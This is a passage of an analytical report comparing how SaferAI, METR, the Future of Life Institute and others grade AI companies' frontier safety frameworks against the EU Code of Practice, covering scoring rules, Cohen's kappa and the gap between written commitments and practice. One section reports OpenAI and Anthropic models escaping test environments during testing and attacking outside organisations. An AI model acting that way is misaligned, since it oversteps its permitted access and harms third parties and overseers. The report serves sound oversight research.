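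Anthropic also benefits because the Institute used Anthropic's compliance framework but not OpenAI's. Anthropic would get 0.5 for coverage if it were judged on its Responsible Scaling Policy alone. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking Anthropic above OpenAI.

SaferAI ranked xAI second of the same five companies for risk modelling and Google DeepMind last. In the grades here, xAI is joint lowest and Google DeepMind is above both OpenAI and xAI. One reason for the difference is that some of the texts graded here are newer than those SaferAI scored. Another is that 60 percent of SaferAI's risk modelling score depends on publishing the risk models and having outsiders validate them, and Measure 3.3 requires neither. A company could therefore improve its SaferAI score considerably without coming closer to meeting this part of the Code.

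### Turning four grades into one

Suppose a company gets 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on the four parts. These grades can be correctly summarized in four ways. The average is 62.5 percent. If only full matches count, the company has met two of the four parts, or 50 percent. If the Measure gets the grade of its weakest part, the result is 0. If any match is enough, the Measure is graded "present".

Here are the same rules applied to the illustrative grades above:

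| Rule | Invented company | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 62.5% | 75% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Parts fully met | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Weakest part | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Any match | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |

Meta and the invented company have the same average grade. The invented company fully meets 50 percent of the parts, compared with Meta's 25 percent, but Meta's lowest grade is higher because it has written something on every part, while the invented company has left one out completely. Someone who chose the rule for combining grades after seeing them could make either company look better.

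Grading by the **weakest part** suits a regulator or a lawyer because the Code's points are cumulative. A signatory that uses excellent methods but ignores its own test results has not followed Measure 3.3. The rule works within a single Measure but not across a whole framework. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0 percent on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so the rule would give them all 0 overall. A regulator would learn more from a list of the Measures in which some part is missing.

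**Parts fully met** suits a company that wants to know how much it still has to write, because any part that needs more work counts as unmet. It measures progress poorly, since a company could improve every partial match and see no change.

**The average** is better for tracking a company's framework across versions, or for comparing many companies, because it reflects small improvements. But it lets strong text on one subject make up for missing text on another. That is usually wrong when comparing frameworks with a legal standard, so a high average should never appear under a heading such as "compliance".

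**Any match** suits research into which subjects companies write about at all, as in METR's present-or-absent marks. In the example, it gives Anthropic and xAI the same result.

SaferAI's composite suggests another rule: take the best grade any company received in each row. For Measure 3.3, that gives 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, or 87.5 percent. This is useful to anyone revising the Code because it shows that, on these grades, for every part except the method, at least one company has written a full commitment.

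Whichever rule the analyst chooses, the way the Code was split into rows can distort the total. Earlier, Measure 4.1, on deciding whether risk is acceptable, was split into ten rows, while Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, might produce two. Suppose a company satisfied both rows of Measure 5.1 and none of Measure 4.1. Averaging all twelve rows gives 17 percent. Averaging within each Measure first, and then across the two, gives 50 percent. The second method is usually better, because the number of rows reflects how the drafters wrote a Measure rather than how much it matters. It still gives every Measure equal weight, which is also a judgement, but the Code provides no weights to use instead.

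A requirement that does not apply, such as the security Commitment for a model less capable than one that anyone can download, should be left out of the average. If the company may have met a requirement in an unpublished document, the grade is unknown and should not be entered as 0. The analyst can instead report the average as a range, which is accurate even when it is awkwardly wide. For example, with grades of 1, 0.5 and two unknowns, the average lies between 37.5 and 87.5 percent.

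### Do percentages suggest too much precision?

The figure "34 percent" is a weighted average of judgements such as "moderately addressed", converted into numbers, though many readers will take it as a measurement, as if someone had counted the safe parts of a policy. The conversion gives the step from "partially" to "moderately" addressed, for instance, the same value as the step from "moderately" to "well" addressed, and nobody has shown that the two steps are equal.

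Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point at the top of SaferAI's table, and raising a single OpenAI grade by one level would erase that lead. OpenAI scored 50 percent on whether a company explains why it leaves some risks out of its framework, a criterion that carries 5 percent of the total weight. If SaferAI had chosen the next level up, 75 percent, OpenAI's total would have risen by 1.25 points. SaferAI accepts that the boundary between neighbouring levels "is not always sharp", so the two companies are best treated as tied. The gap between either of them and Cohere, at 8 percent, is far too large for one or two changed grades to explain.

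SaferAI's main defence, and a strong one, is that it has published the quotes and reasons behind every score, so readers who disagree can reach their own conclusions. The calculation in the previous paragraph and the earlier one that put Anthropic ahead of xAI on risk modelling both required the published cell scores and weights. Letter grades look less exact but can be harder to check. For example, outsiders cannot trace the Future of Life Institute's grades to particular judgements.

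But published reasons help only the people who read them. Journalists and investors will usually see the total and the ranking, and few will open an appendix with 780 entries. The reasons also can't settle how much each criterion should count, because that depends on priorities, not on the text. An author who publishes a percentage can reduce the problem by rounding it to the nearest five or ten points, grouping companies with similar scores, and showing whether the order changes under another reasonable set of weights.

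In a crosswalk with the Code, the analyst could often leave out the overall percentage. Meta can't work out what to change from a total of 62.5 percent for Measure 3.3. The individual cells show that, on the Institute's evidence, it needs to cover harmful manipulation, name its modelling techniques, and explain how evaluation and monitoring results feed into its threat models.

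## Why analysts reach different verdicts

SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored twelve company frameworks, gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, another project that grades AI companies on safety, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes the difference to the evidence each project used. SaferAI graded only the commitments in the frameworks, and Meta's framework is more explicit than Google DeepMind's about risk modelling and monitoring after release. Other assessments also give credit for safety research and model cards, so both scores could be right.

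Conflicts between published verdicts usually have one or more of four causes:

- The analysts read different documents, or different versions of the same one.
- They tested different requirements under the same heading.
- They used different grading rules, so that a vague sentence earned a tick from one and a low score from another.
- They read the same sentence against the same requirement, under the same rule, and still disagreed.

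A conflict over documents, requirements or grading rules mostly disappears once readers know about it, because the verdicts turn out to answer separate questions. A real difference of reading remains, and the analysts have to argue it out. Here is how four prominent conflicts sort:

| Subject | Verdicts that seem to conflict | Main cause | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Present in all twelve policies; median governance score of 20%; no oversight body at xAI | Different requirements and grading rules | Almost nothing |
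| Audit | OpenAI's security audits appear under the Code's assurance duty; OpenAI scores 0% for internal audit | Different requirements | Whether an internal safety group can provide assurance |
| Halting | Eight or nine policies have conditions; companies keep wide discretion; companies have weakened their pledges | Different versions and grading rules | How much discretion a promise can contain and still count |
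| Overall practice | Below the Code's bar; aligned with the Code | Different documents, dates and subjects | Whether the public text supports "aligned" on particular Measures |

### Accountability

METR found accountability in all twelve policies because its definition requires only a stated plan. The definition begins "Intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms".

SaferAI asked for much more, scoring governance on 20 criteria that cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. Some require a particular post or body, and the median company scored 0 percent on having an executive risk officer, a management-level risk committee or a central risk function.

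Amazon's policy received both verdicts. METR counts the policy as having accountability. SaferAI gave Amazon 75 percent for its release procedure, in which senior leaders review a report on the safeguards before deciding whether to go ahead. But it gave Amazon 0 percent on several other items, including internal audit, board oversight and having an advisory committee. Amazon's governance score was 21 percent, more than a third of which came from decision-making.

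The Future of Life Institute asked more narrowly whether xAI's framework names a body to oversee risk management, and found that it does not. SaferAI agrees, giving xAI no more than 10 percent for a board risk committee and 0 percent for any other oversight body. The Institute also noted that xAI designates risk owners and intends to publish information for outside reviewers on how well it follows its framework. Those intentions would satisfy METR's definition, so all three findings about xAI are compatible.

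The Institute's finding is the most useful of the three for a crosswalk with the Code because it comes closest to what Measure 8.1 requires. SaferAI's percentages can mislead here because SaferAI scored board committees and other oversight bodies as separate criteria and averaged them. OpenAI got 90 percent for its board's Safety and Security Committee and 0 percent for having no other oversight body, which averaged to 45 percent for oversight. In the Institute's paraphrase of the Code, either a board committee or a suitable independent body is enough, so OpenAI's lack of a second body would not count against it.

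### Whether a security audit provides assurance

Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign responsibility for assurance, or checking that its processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk are adequate. The Future of Life Institute filled OpenAI's table cell for this duty with the company's promise, in its Preparedness Framework, that outside auditors will regularly validate its security controls. A reader could easily take the filled cell to mean that OpenAI meets the requirement.

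SaferAI quotes the same promise in its appendix and counted it towards OpenAI's grade of 50 percent for external auditors. It found no mention of internal audit and gave OpenAI 0 percent for that, the same grade as Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. The two grades average to 25 percent for audit.

The Institute and SaferAI therefore don't disagree about what OpenAI wrote. The Institute collected text on the subject and gave no verdict, while SaferAI graded internal and external audit separately. Neither directly answers the question a crosswalk would ask, which is whether the text meets the Measure. Splitting the duty into parts gives a fairly clear answer:

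| Part of the assurance duty | What OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has responsibility for assurance | No audit function or assurance role | Not found |
| The checks cover risk assessment and mitigation as a whole | Audits of security controls; stress tests of other safeguards if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them | Partial: nothing on whether its risk assessments are sound |
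| The findings go to the board or a similar supervisory body | Reports on security assessments go to OpenAI's leadership; the board's committee can ask for reports | Partial: no promise to send them to the board |
| Outside auditors take part where appropriate | Regular third-party security audits | Match, for security only |

A security audit alone doesn't meet the Measure. An auditor could confirm that nobody can steal a model's weights without checking whether OpenAI had tested the model properly for biological risks. OpenAI's promise of a security audit fits better in the rows for Commitment 6, which covers security.

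Graders can disagree about whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group provides internal assurance. A lenient grader could plausibly say it does, because the group oversees the design and implementation of the Preparedness Framework and adherence to it. The strict reading, that it does not, seems better. The group also reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do, so it would partly be checking its own work, and the Code lists monitoring and assurance as separate responsibilities. Searching the Preparedness Framework further would not settle this difference of interpretation, but OpenAI's later compliance document might if it assigns the assurance role to someone else.

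SaferAI also seems to have graded similar-sounding texts differently on its external audit criterion. Cohere got 25 percent for penetration testing and outside red teams, while Amazon got 50 percent for red teaming by specialised firms and academics, although SaferAI noted that Amazon doesn't specify whether these testers are as independent as auditors. Some detail in Cohere's framework may justify the lower grade, but raising it one level would add 2.5 points to Cohere's governance score of 7 percent.

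### Promises to halt

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and for halting development in eight. The passages behind these counts, which METR printed next to Measure 4.2, on when a company may proceed with a model, vary a great deal:

| Company | What METR counted | The company's text | What could still let it proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Deployment and development | Will pause both if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Its own judgement that mitigation is sufficient |
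| Amazon | Deployment | Will not deploy a model over a threshold until it has added appropriate safeguards | Its own judgement that the safeguards are appropriate |
| OpenAI | Deployment and development | Advisers can find safeguards insufficient; development halts at the "Critical" level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Leadership makes the final decision and can accept remaining risk |
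| xAI | Deployment | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | Expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark" |
| NVIDIA | Development | Has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | Anything, since the passage gives no condition |

xAI's exception comes from the Future of Life Institute's table. METR's passages on halting do not include it, so a reader who relied on them alone would think xAI's limit was firmer than it is.

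SaferAI's emphasis on discretion concerns the last column. It gave ten of the twelve companies at least 50 percent for defining how they make release decisions, the strongest part of decision-making. But it objects that the procedures often leave the outcome open, by using phrases such as "may consider" and giving executives final authority. METR's counts are compatible with this criticism because METR recorded whether a condition exists, while SaferAI considered how much it binds the company.

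The stricter rule suggested earlier for weak verbs would give NVIDIA's passage no credit, lowering METR's count for development from eight to seven. OpenAI's deployment passage is harder to grade. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI firmly promises not to deploy models at the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, but the same executives who want to release the model decide what "sufficiently" means. Reasonable graders could differ on whether that deserves a full match with Measure 4.2, since the Code also leaves the decision to the company.

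The claim that companies have weakened their pledges concerns change over time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's 2026 reviewers said this of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The reviewers' specific complaint was that the four had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. How this fits with METR's counts depends on the company:

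- **Anthropic changed its text after METR's count.** METR quoted version 2.2, in which Anthropic promised to pause training if it had not yet put the required security in place. Version 3 removed the company's unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, as SaferAI notes. METR's entry was correct in December 2025 and out of date by the time the reviewers' grades came out in July.
- **Google DeepMind had already changed its text.** METR used version 3.0, which lets the company justify a deployment partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors. SaferAI found no such provision in version 2.0. A condition for halting can be both present and weaker than it used to be.
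- **OpenAI's text was the same for both.** METR and the 2026 reviewers used the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, so the reviewers were presumably comparing it with an earlier version, which METR's count does not do.

For Meta, the Axios article gives no passage to check.

Graders have to use some judgement even where the text has clearly changed. Anthropic's current policy still promises to delay development in some circumstances when the company has a significant lead. A grader could call the old pledge "weakened" because the policy keeps that promise, or "eliminated" because the pledge no longer applies when competitors are close.

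The best evidence on the general direction comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. It coded each commitment with labels such as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to another document. Of the changes it traced, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. This supports the reviewers' impression, although it covers every kind of commitment, not just commitments to pause. The figure is also higher because Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way but weakened it in another.

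Zhu also found that outsiders can easily miss such changes. In their own accounts of their revisions, the companies did not identify 64 percent of the material changes on a strict standard and 30 percent on a lenient one. In nine cases, a company changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label. Two analysts could therefore cite the same version of a policy but be reading different documents. Saving a copy of each file would prevent this.

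### Below the bar or aligned with it

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute concluded that companies' safety practices fell below the bar set by emerging standards, including the Code. In July 2026, OpenAI described its own practices as aligned with the Code. These look like opposite verdicts, but they have little in common:

| | The Institute's claim | OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | The industry as a whole | One company |
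| **Standard** | Several emerging standards, of which the Code is one | The Code |
| **Evidence** | Mostly public documents, plus survey answers | OpenAI's knowledge of its own practices, which it summarises in public |
| **Who judged** | Outside experts whom the Institute chose | OpenAI |
| **Date** | Before OpenAI published its compliance document | After it |

Neither claim rests on a published clause-by-clause assessment. Both organisations also have a stake in the answer. OpenAI has to satisfy a regulator that can now fine it. The Institute, as Axios points out, has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several members of its 2026 panel share its concerns. These interests are a reason to check the evidence behind each claim rather than dismiss either.

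Checking individual Measures is a better test. The Institute's complaint about independent oversight doesn't apply well to OpenAI, at least if a board committee that can reverse decisions counts as independent. Its complaint about measurable thresholds is more accurate. OpenAI's public compliance document still has no tiers for harmful manipulation, so the public text does not support a verdict of "aligned" on that row.

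"Aligned" is also a weaker word than "compliant". A company could fairly use it if its practices follow the Code's structure and meet most of its Measures. The Institute's "below the bar" could still be true of an industry in which one or two companies come close. Understanding why the verdicts differ resolves most of this conflict and leaves a list of rows to check.

Some objections concern the standard itself. Mistral, which received a failing grade in the Institute's 2026 index, told Axios that the index penalises open models and that users of these models can build in the safety controls they need. This dispute is about what a developer should have to do, so a closer reading of Mistral's documents would not resolve it.

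### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Analysts who use the same documents, requirements and grading rule can measure how often they still disagree. The simplest measure is the share of cells they grade the same. Two people grading at random would also agree some of the time, so Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

Suppose two analysts grade the same 40 cells:

| | Second analyst: match | Second analyst: no match | Total |
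|---|---|---|---|
| **First analyst: match** | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| **First analyst: no match** | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| **Total** | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The two analysts agree on 30 of the 40 cells, or 75 percent. The first says "match" 65 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. If their grades were unrelated, both would say "match" on 0.65 × 0.60 = 39 percent of cells and "no match" on 0.35 × 0.40 = 14 percent. They would then agree on 53 percent of cells by chance.

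Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.22 / 0.47 ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call a value around 0.47 "moderate". In a crosswalk, a value like that would mean that a quarter of the verdicts depended on who graded them.

Kappa does not show why the analysts disagreed, so they still need to go through the ten disputed cells. Suppose they find that in six of them, one analyst had missed a compliance document that contained the promise. After regrading, both say "match" on 26 cells and "no match" on 10. They disagree on the other four, with each analyst saying "match" on two. Raw agreement rises to 90 percent and kappa to about 0.76. The four remaining disagreements are differences in how the analysts interpret the text.

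Kappa works badly when nearly every cell gets the same grade. If both analysts graded 36 of 40 cells "match" and each gave that grade alone on 2 others, they would agree 90 percent of the time, but kappa would be slightly below zero. If two people checking METR's accountability row both marked all twelve policies "present", kappa would be undefined, because chance agreement would also be 100 percent. It is therefore best to publish the table of counts along with kappa.

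A scale with partial matches needs a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between the top and bottom grades. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score on 60 percent and were within one level on all but one control. Weighted kappa was 0.58 when the penalty grew in proportion to the gap between scores, and 0.73 when it grew with the square of the gap. Because the choice of weights made such a large difference, an analyst should choose them before grading.

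The assessors mostly disagreed where a document described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but nothing showed that the system enforced it. Company policies consist almost entirely of such descriptions, so graders who haven't agreed whether to judge a policy's text or the company's conduct will probably often disagree in the same way.

### Which comparisons have measured agreement

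No one seems to have published a figure for how often independent human graders agree when they compare company policies with the Code. METR doesn't give one with its table of counts. SaferAI's reviewers "iterated until disagreements were minimal", which probably improved the scores, but readers can't tell from this how far apart the reviewers were at the start. Only the Future of Life Institute could calculate agreement among its experts, because their grades are confidential.

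Zhu reported agreement only between AI coders. A Claude-based system did the first round of coding, and Zhu later had the same model repeat it three times. The runs agreed closely on whether a commitment had been strengthened, weakened or removed, with a Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but usable with more than two raters) of 0.90 to 0.91. On whether the company had announced the change fully, partly or not at all, alpha was 0.76 to 0.80 for the rows where that choice arose. "Partly" seems to be a difficult category for AI coders too. These figures show the model is consistent, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and no human coded the rows independently of Zhu.

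Related work has the same gap. In *UGAF-ITS*, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) built a crosswalk that merges 154 obligations from the AI Act and two other AI governance documents into 12 controls for transport systems. They published their rules and decisions but did not measure agreement between coders, and they acknowledge that "reproducibility is not the same as agreement". They plan a test that is a good model for a crosswalk with the Code: two outside practitioners will use the published rules to code a sample of 30 obligations, with a target kappa of at least 0.70. *UGAF-ITS* says the crosswalk will need revision if kappa falls well below that target.

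### Automated compliance checking

Publicly available compliance tools are not good enough to reduce the variation between graders, though software could in principle do so, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, September 2026). The study examined 12 tools presented as helping people work out their duties under the AI Act. Most are online questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as documentation or test results.

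The tools are better at classifying an AI system than at checking what its provider has done. Ten of the 12 cover the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. Nine cover the rule on which general-purpose models have systemic risk, but only six cover Article 55, which sets out the duties of those models' providers. A tool that leaves out Article 55 is of little help with the Code's safety chapter.

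The answers can also be unstable. Given the same scenario and prompt, one chatbot wrongly classified the system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its verdict from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The second verdict happened to be correct, but a tool that changes its verdict when a user objects is of little use to an auditor. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a crosswalk that uses one should still record which model and prompt produced each verdict.

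Tao and colleagues also found no tool that checked whether users' answers were complete or consistent before it reached a conclusion. In the reports from the eight questionnaire tools, an average of 65 percent of sentences contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is appropriate in legal advice, but the reports often didn't explain which missing fact would settle the matter. The study's two annotators resolved disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate an agreement statistic.

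These tools assess AI systems from a user's description rather than comparing a company's policy with a clause. Other studies suggest that language models can grade well when the task is narrow. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, used two models to score other models' answers on safety tests sorted under the Code's four mandatory risks. The graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.82. But each test came with its own scoring criterion, whereas a crosswalk grader often has to decide what a word like "appropriate" requires.

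Butt and colleagues describe PASTA, a tool closer to compliance work, which uses language models to assess AI systems against five policies. Its results had a correlation of at least 0.626 with experts' judgements. Correlation is a weaker test than agreement, though, because a tool that graded every cell one level too low would correlate perfectly with the experts without ever giving the same grade.

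Zhu's study is the closest to a crosswalk because it used an AI system to pair commitments across long policy documents. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, including the doubtful ones, and corrected 4 codes for how a commitment had changed and 56 for whether the company had announced the change. Many of those 56 corrections came from a "partly announced" category that Zhu added after the first round, rather than from simple mistakes. Even so, the results suggest using a model to find and pair passages and having people decide the partial matches. To test whether a model could also grade the cells, an analyst could have two people and the model grade the same sample separately, then compare the kappa for each pair of graders.

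## What a match in the text shows about practice

Even when every grader agrees that a policy matches a Measure, the company may not be doing what it wrote. Readers can easily take "the company has a policy of testing for biological risks" to mean "the company tests for biological risks". The difference matters because the Code usually requires the testing itself.

### From a sentence in a policy to a practice

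Suppose a company writes "We will test every new model for biological risks before release", and an analyst records a match. A reader can conclude that the company's newest model has had a good biological test only if five things are true:

1. The sentence is still in force.
2. It is definite enough for someone to tell whether the company kept it.
3. It applies to the model and the situation in question.
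4. The company ran the test.
5. The test was good enough to find the danger.

Even if each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, all five would be true only about a third of the time. An analyst can check from the documents whether the sentence is current and definite, and often whether it applies. Checking whether the company ran the test, and ran it well, requires evidence of what the company did.

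Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their policy changes did not clearly identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. A reader who follows the announcements but not the full texts will therefore tend to think that commitments still stand after companies have weakened or removed them.

A revision can keep a promise but make it harder to check. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate research and development. Its example was a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, which an outsider could at least have tried to measure. As Zhu notes, the later version refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

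A match in the text shows little about practice in situations the commitment doesn't cover. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. A reader would have learned little about either event from a match on safeguards for released models, because both happened in testing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", so the public text leaves unclear whether OpenAI's promises applied.

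It is also uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research activities, and legal experts doubted in October that it covered these incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the Commission's thinking said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

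SaferAI warns in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it checked whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is well designed. A company could promise outside audits and then choose auditors with too little expertise or independence. To judge quality, SaferAI would have needed internal documents and data on whether safeguards work as intended, which it did not have.

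Companies may not have that data either. An OECD analysis looked at 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes, according to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A company can therefore sincerely believe it is carrying out its policy and still be wrong about the result.

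### Text without practice, and practice without text

A reader who treats text as conduct can make two opposite mistakes. One is to credit a company for something it only wrote down.

SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. xAI's framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so it was arguably not binding. Even so, anyone who had used the draft to predict what xAI would do would have been wrong.

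Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations also exceeded the draft's thresholds, which xAI left out of the final version in August. An analyst who compared Grok 4 only with the final text would have missed this.

The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The policy could get a good grade under Measure 8.3, on risk culture, even though Meta's employees had good reason to keep quiet.

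The opposite mistake is to mark a company down for something it does but has not published. A company might not publish how it protects its model weights because the details would help a thief, or it might avoid detailed promises for fear of legal liability. SaferAI accepts that it may underrate companies with strong internal practices and sparse documents. It argues that it chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score still shows a poor framework. That is a fair way to judge a document, but it doesn't show which company is safer.

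Publishing grades can make a framework's text less reliable as evidence of practice. SaferAI notes that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A crosswalk with the Code would create the same incentive, because companies could improve their grades most easily by adding a sentence to their frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute goes further than SaferAI and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its evidence is narrower than this claim. The Institute compared reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. A chief executive who speaks warmly about safety while the company lobbies against a safety bill may be inconsistent, but this doesn't show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run.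 The Institute could seldom check that kind of promise from outside the companies.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep their pledges concerns earlier voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that companies fulfilled these inconsistently, doing best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights.

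This matches the findings of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied 16 companies that made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The study split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, much as an analyst would split the Code into rows. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

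The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 percent.

| Commitment or indicator | Average score | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they make no audio or image models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored 0, although publicity helps a company attract reports |
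| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored 0; some may have kept good security secret |
| Sharing information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, through agreements with a US government institute |

Bengio and colleagues describe content marking as the area of highest commitment. The first row overstates the companies' performance, because part of that score comes from companies that had nothing to mark. The 84 percent is a fairer figure, and it is still the highest for any commitment.

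The average score for model weights is 17 percent in the study's abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. The lower figure must be closer, because the average cannot be higher than about 21 percent if, as also reported in the results, eleven of the 16 companies scored 0 and none of the others scored above 66.7 percent.

The overall result of 53 percent is the share of promises for which Wang and colleagues found convincing published evidence, not the share that companies kept. The share kept could be higher, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence. It could also be lower, because the evidence came from the companies themselves and the researchers gave credit for a positive step even if other conduct contradicted it. A score of 1 also does not show that the pledge caused the practice, since a company may have been doing the same thing before it signed.

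Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 percent. If each gave a 1 to about half the items, kappa would be roughly 0.5. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as a promise to "advance privacy". Nobody can check whether a company kept a promise that vague, because it isn't clear what the promise requires.

The study's average may not hold for frontier safety frameworks. A company writes its own framework, usually in more detail than the White House pledges, and can leave out anything it doesn't intend to do, which should make its promises easier to keep. But some of those promises, such as holding back a finished model, are far more expensive.

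There does not seem to be a comparable study of whether companies follow their published frameworks. The nearest thing from 2026 is a comparison between two sets of grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. One set covers companies' safety frameworks, and the other covers risk assessment, which the Institute graded on tests companies had run on their current models rather than on what they had promised. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have the four best grades in both sets, and xAI is fifth in both. The other four companies all got an F for risk assessment and a D- or an F for their frameworks.

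This suggests that companies that write more also test more, which is a reason to read their policies. The evidence is fairly weak, because the same panel graded both subjects and relied largely on what companies chose to publish. It also doesn't show whether a company kept any particular promise, since a company with a good framework and good testing overall could still have broken the commitment a reader cares about.

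A study of adherence would also have to account for promises that companies withdraw before they have to keep them, such as Anthropic's former pledge to pause training. Withdrawing a pledge is different from breaking it, and a company that always edited its policy in time would have a perfect record against its current text. The study would therefore need to compare the company's conduct with the policy in force at the time of each decision.

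### How much a match should change a reader's estimate

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much a reader can learn from a match. In this example, 100 of 200 companies have a certain safety practice. Before reading any policies, a reader would therefore put the chance that a given company has the practice at 50 percent.

Suppose 100 of 200 companies have a practice. Of those 100, 90 state it in their policies. Of the 100 without it, 60 state it anyway, perhaps because they plan to start or because it looks good. The statement therefore appears in 150 policies, 90 of them from companies that have the practice. Finding it in a company's policy raises the probability that the company has the practice from 50 to 60 percent.

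Now suppose a law requires every company to include such a sentence in its policy, and 85 of the 100 companies without the practice do so. Of the 175 companies whose policies now have the sentence, 90 have the practice. That is about 51 percent, so a match is almost no evidence that a company has the practice.

| | Companies with the practice that write it down | Companies without it that write it down | Chance of the practice if the text is there | Chance of the practice if the text is missing |
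|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policy | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 20% |
| Legal pressure to include the text | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 51% | 40% |

In both cases, a missing sentence is more informative than a match. With voluntary policies, a match adds 10 points to the probability that a company has the practice, but a gap subtracts 30, because we assumed that 90 percent of companies with the practice mention it. A gap would be much less informative for something companies prefer to keep secret, such as the details of their security.

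Compliance documents are closer to the second row, which is another reason to keep them in a separate column from voluntary policies.

A law can also change what companies do. Suppose it led 40 of the 100 companies without the practice to adopt it, so that 140 of the 200, or 70 percent, now had it. If 90 percent of companies with the practice and 85 percent of those without it wrote it down, a match would raise the probability that a company has the practice only from 70 to 71 percent. The law would have worked, but the text would still be almost useless for identifying which companies have the practice.

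### Whether penalties make the text more reliable

The calculation assumes that companies face no penalty for empty promises, but under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to SaferAI. Companies now have a reason to leave out commitments they don't intend to keep.

Suppose the threat of a fine cuts the number of empty promises in the imagined group of 200 companies from 60 to 30. A match would then raise the probability of the practice to 75 percent, since 90 of the 120 companies with the sentence would follow the practice. So legal involvement doesn't always make text less informative. SB 53 weakens the evidence by requiring companies to include a sentence, but also strengthens it by penalizing companies that break it.

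How much the penalty helps depends on several things:

- **The wording.** Penalties add weight mainly to firm commitments, and they give lawyers a reason to soften them.
- **The chance of detection.** Anyone can notice that a company released a model without a promised report. Few people outside the company would know that it had skipped an internal test.
- **The size of the fine.** One million dollars is small for the largest developers, though a company could face several fines, along with bad publicity.
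- **What counts as a violation.** SaferAI notes that this remains legally unclear.

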